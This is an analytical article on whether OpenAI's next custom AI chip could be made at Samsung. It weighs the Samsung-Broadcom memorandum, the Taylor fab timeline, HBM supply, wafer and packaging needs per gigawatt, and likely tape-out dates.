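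Broadcom matters most here because it is OpenAI's design partner. In July, Samsung and Broadcom signed a memorandum of understanding on memory and chip manufacturing that they expect to be worth more than $200 billion through 2030 (Evertiq's *Samsung, Broadcom expand collaboration across memory, foundry tech* (2026)). The memorandum also covers advanced packaging (Yang, *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*).

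The memorandum makes a Samsung-made OpenAI chip easier to imagine, since Broadcom could remain the design partner and would already be working with Samsung's process. But it's much weaker evidence for such a chip than the $200 billion figure suggests. AI accelerators come up in the part about memory, where Samsung plans to supply HBM for them. The manufacturing part covers processes of 2 nanometers and below, and TechSpot's *Samsung lands Broadcom AI chip deal worth more than $200 billion* (2026) mentions only communications chips for it. The memorandum also isn't an order, and three months later *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) still called Broadcom's 2-nanometer orders "potential" and tied them to Samsung's performance in Texas.

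Samsung plans to make Tesla's chips at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. In September, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that production was starting ahead of schedule. But on 29 October Samsung told investors only that the clean room was running and that it had begun moving equipment in, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* ("Samsung: next year's HBM sold out, ten more long-term memory contracts under negotiation") (권, 2026). *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) forecasts mass production in 2027. Samsung's own statement is the most reliable of these, so any production in September must have been very limited.

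A second factory at Taylor is also less certain than some reports suggest. On 26 October, 고 (2026) wrote in *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설···삼성 파운드리 반격* ("Samsung's foundry fights back, expanding Taylor with Nvidia and Broadcom") that construction was getting fully under way. Three days later, Samsung said it was considering additional factories but gave no location or schedule.

In September, Hsiao described Samsung's foundry as "running out of capacity". Samsung has since said it expects demand for its processes of 8 nanometers and below to far exceed capacity in 2027, with utilization above 100%, meaning the lines would run beyond their rated output. It is adding capacity at 8, 4 and 2 nanometers.

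By late 2026 Samsung had less need to fill empty lines by offering new customers low prices and plenty of attention, even though analysts believe its foundry business is still losing money. OpenAI therefore probably can't count on low prices or on getting capacity at short notice. It would have to reserve capacity long before tape-out, and the talks between the companies may be partly about that.

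### Samsung's part in the memory

Samsung is much better established as a memory supplier. Besides the memory planned for Stargate, it probably supplies Jalapeño's HBM4, according to Shan and colleagues.

If they are right, Samsung's foundry already makes part of Jalapeño, because it manufactures the base die under each Samsung HBM4 stack on its 4-nanometer process. Samsung told investors that the base die's yield was among the best its foundry had ever achieved, even though mass production had only recently begun. That is encouraging, but a base die is a small chip on an older process, so its yield is weak evidence of how well Samsung could make a huge 2-nanometer processor.

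Memory could hold back OpenAI's next chip whichever foundry makes it. A gigawatt of Jalapeño chips needs about 4.8 million stacks of HBM, at six per chip. 권 reports that Samsung had sold its entire 2027 supply of HBM and that customers were still asking for more. Samsung had signed long-term memory contracts with 10 large customers and was negotiating with another 10, but didn't name any of them.

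A chip entering service in 2028 would probably use HBM4E, the next version of high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung plans to start mass-producing in the first half of 2027. Samsung expects memory to stay scarce in 2028. One reason is that HBM4E and its successor use larger dies and need more wiring steps, so a factory of a given size produces fewer chips.

### Wafers per gigawatt

Tom's Hardware saw the prospect of two foundries as a sign that OpenAI needs enormous volumes. A 300-millimeter wafer holds about 60 dies of Jalapeño's size, of which about 42 would work at an assumed yield of 70%. A gigawatt of capacity takes about 800,000 chips, so it would need about 19,000 wafers.

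Samsung might get a lower yield at first. The table shows the effect, using the example of 2.5 gigawatts in a year, half of what Broadcom forecasts for OpenAI in 2028.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | Wafers per month for 2.5 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 19,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 30 | 27,000 | 5,600 |
| 30% | 18 | 44,000 | 9,300 |

The next chip's specifications will differ. If its compute die were the same size but rated at 1,000 watts, and the rest of the rack's power use grew in proportion, a gigawatt of capacity would need only about 13,000 wafers at 70% yield.

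Neither foundry regularly publishes its capacity for a single process, so any comparison is rough. Industry estimates from around the end of 2025 put TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity at 100,000 wafers a month or more, and Samsung's 2-nanometer capacity at around 20,000 by the end of 2026. At 70% yield, making the chips for all 5 gigawatts forecast for 2028 would take about 8,000 wafers a month, or 8% of TSMC's capacity. Making half of those chips at Samsung would take 20% of its capacity at the same yield, and almost 50% at 30% yield.

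TSMC could handle OpenAI's plans alone, but other customers want the same wafers, and OpenAI is newer and smaller than most of them. At Samsung, OpenAI could be one of the largest customers for the process, which might get it more engineering help but would also leave it more exposed to any problem with the process.

Packaging is probably a tighter limit than the processor wafers. If the base under a Jalapeño package measures 45 by 45 millimeters, a reasonable guess given the dies and memory it holds, 26 fit on a wafer. A gigawatt would then take about 31,000 packaging wafers, compared with 19,000 processor wafers. Five gigawatts in a year would take about 13,000 packaging wafers a month, or roughly 13% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity if TSMC can process about 100,000 a month. Nvidia already uses a large share of that capacity.

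Samsung would therefore relieve the shortage much more if it packaged the chips as well as making the dies. If TSMC packaged Samsung's dies, OpenAI would still have to wait for TSMC's packaging capacity.

Whether a second foundry implies large volumes depends on which of Tesla's two patterns OpenAI follows, making the same chip at both foundries or a different chip at each. Suppose adapting one chip to a second foundry costs $200 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. That adds $2,000 per chip over 100,000 chips, or about a tenth of the estimated price, and $200 per chip over a million, or about 1%. Making the same chip at both foundries therefore makes sense mainly at high volume, so Tom's Hardware's reasoning holds in that case. If each foundry makes a different chip, OpenAI doesn't pay for a duplicate design, and it could just as well be using Samsung for bargaining power or insurance.

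### When the next chip could arrive

Jalapeño needs about 13 months from tape-out to planned first deployment and about two years from tape-out to bulk output. Assuming that no later chip had taped out by the end of September 2026, the same intervals give these dates:

| Case | Tape-out | First deployment | Bulk output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest possible | October 2026 | November 2027 | October 2028 |
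| Gen 2, designed as quickly as Jalapeño | May 2027 | June 2028 | May 2029 |
| Gen 2, after a late change of foundry costing six months | November 2027 | December 2028 | November 2029 |
| Gen 3, one year behind Gen 2 | May 2028 | June 2029 | May 2030 |

The May 2027 date depends on RTL work on Gen 2 having begun around August 2026. All the dates depend on OpenAI getting enough wafers, memory and packaging, and on data centers being ready for the chips. They also include time for one revision of the silicon, since Jalapeño's 13 months include the B0 stepping. A second revision could add about half a year.

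OpenAI might well be faster the second time because it now has working software, an experienced team and a rack design it may be able to reuse. The financing trouble may also have slowed Jalapeño's increase in output as much as engineering did. But a move to Samsung would combine a new chip with a new process, new packaging and possibly a new plant, and a delay in any one of them would hold up the rest.

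Samsung's own plans suggest that thirteen months to a first deployment is plausible there but leaves little room for problems. The company told investors that a large customer's new 2-nanometer product would enter mass production in the second half of 2027. It didn't name the customer, but Tesla is the obvious candidate. If the product is Tesla's AI5, which taped out at Samsung in July 2026, mass production would start 12 to 17 months after tape-out, even though AI5 has simpler packaging than OpenAI's chip.

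Broadcom forecasts more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor, Gen 2, in 2028. At Jalapeño's pace, Gen 2 would have had to tape out by mid-2026 to reach bulk output by mid-2028. Most of the 2028 volume will probably be Jalapeño, unless Gen 2 is further along than OpenAI has said or its production grows much faster than Jalapeño's. Moving Gen 2 to Samsung late would push nearly all of its volume into 2029 or beyond.

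Gen 3's schedule leaves more time to bring in a new foundry, but the chip would arrive in bulk only after the 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom is due to end in 2029. In October Samsung said it had settled plans with some customers to develop test chips for its next process, at 1.4 nanometers. Early work on Gen 3 could be one of these projects, but Samsung did not name the customers.
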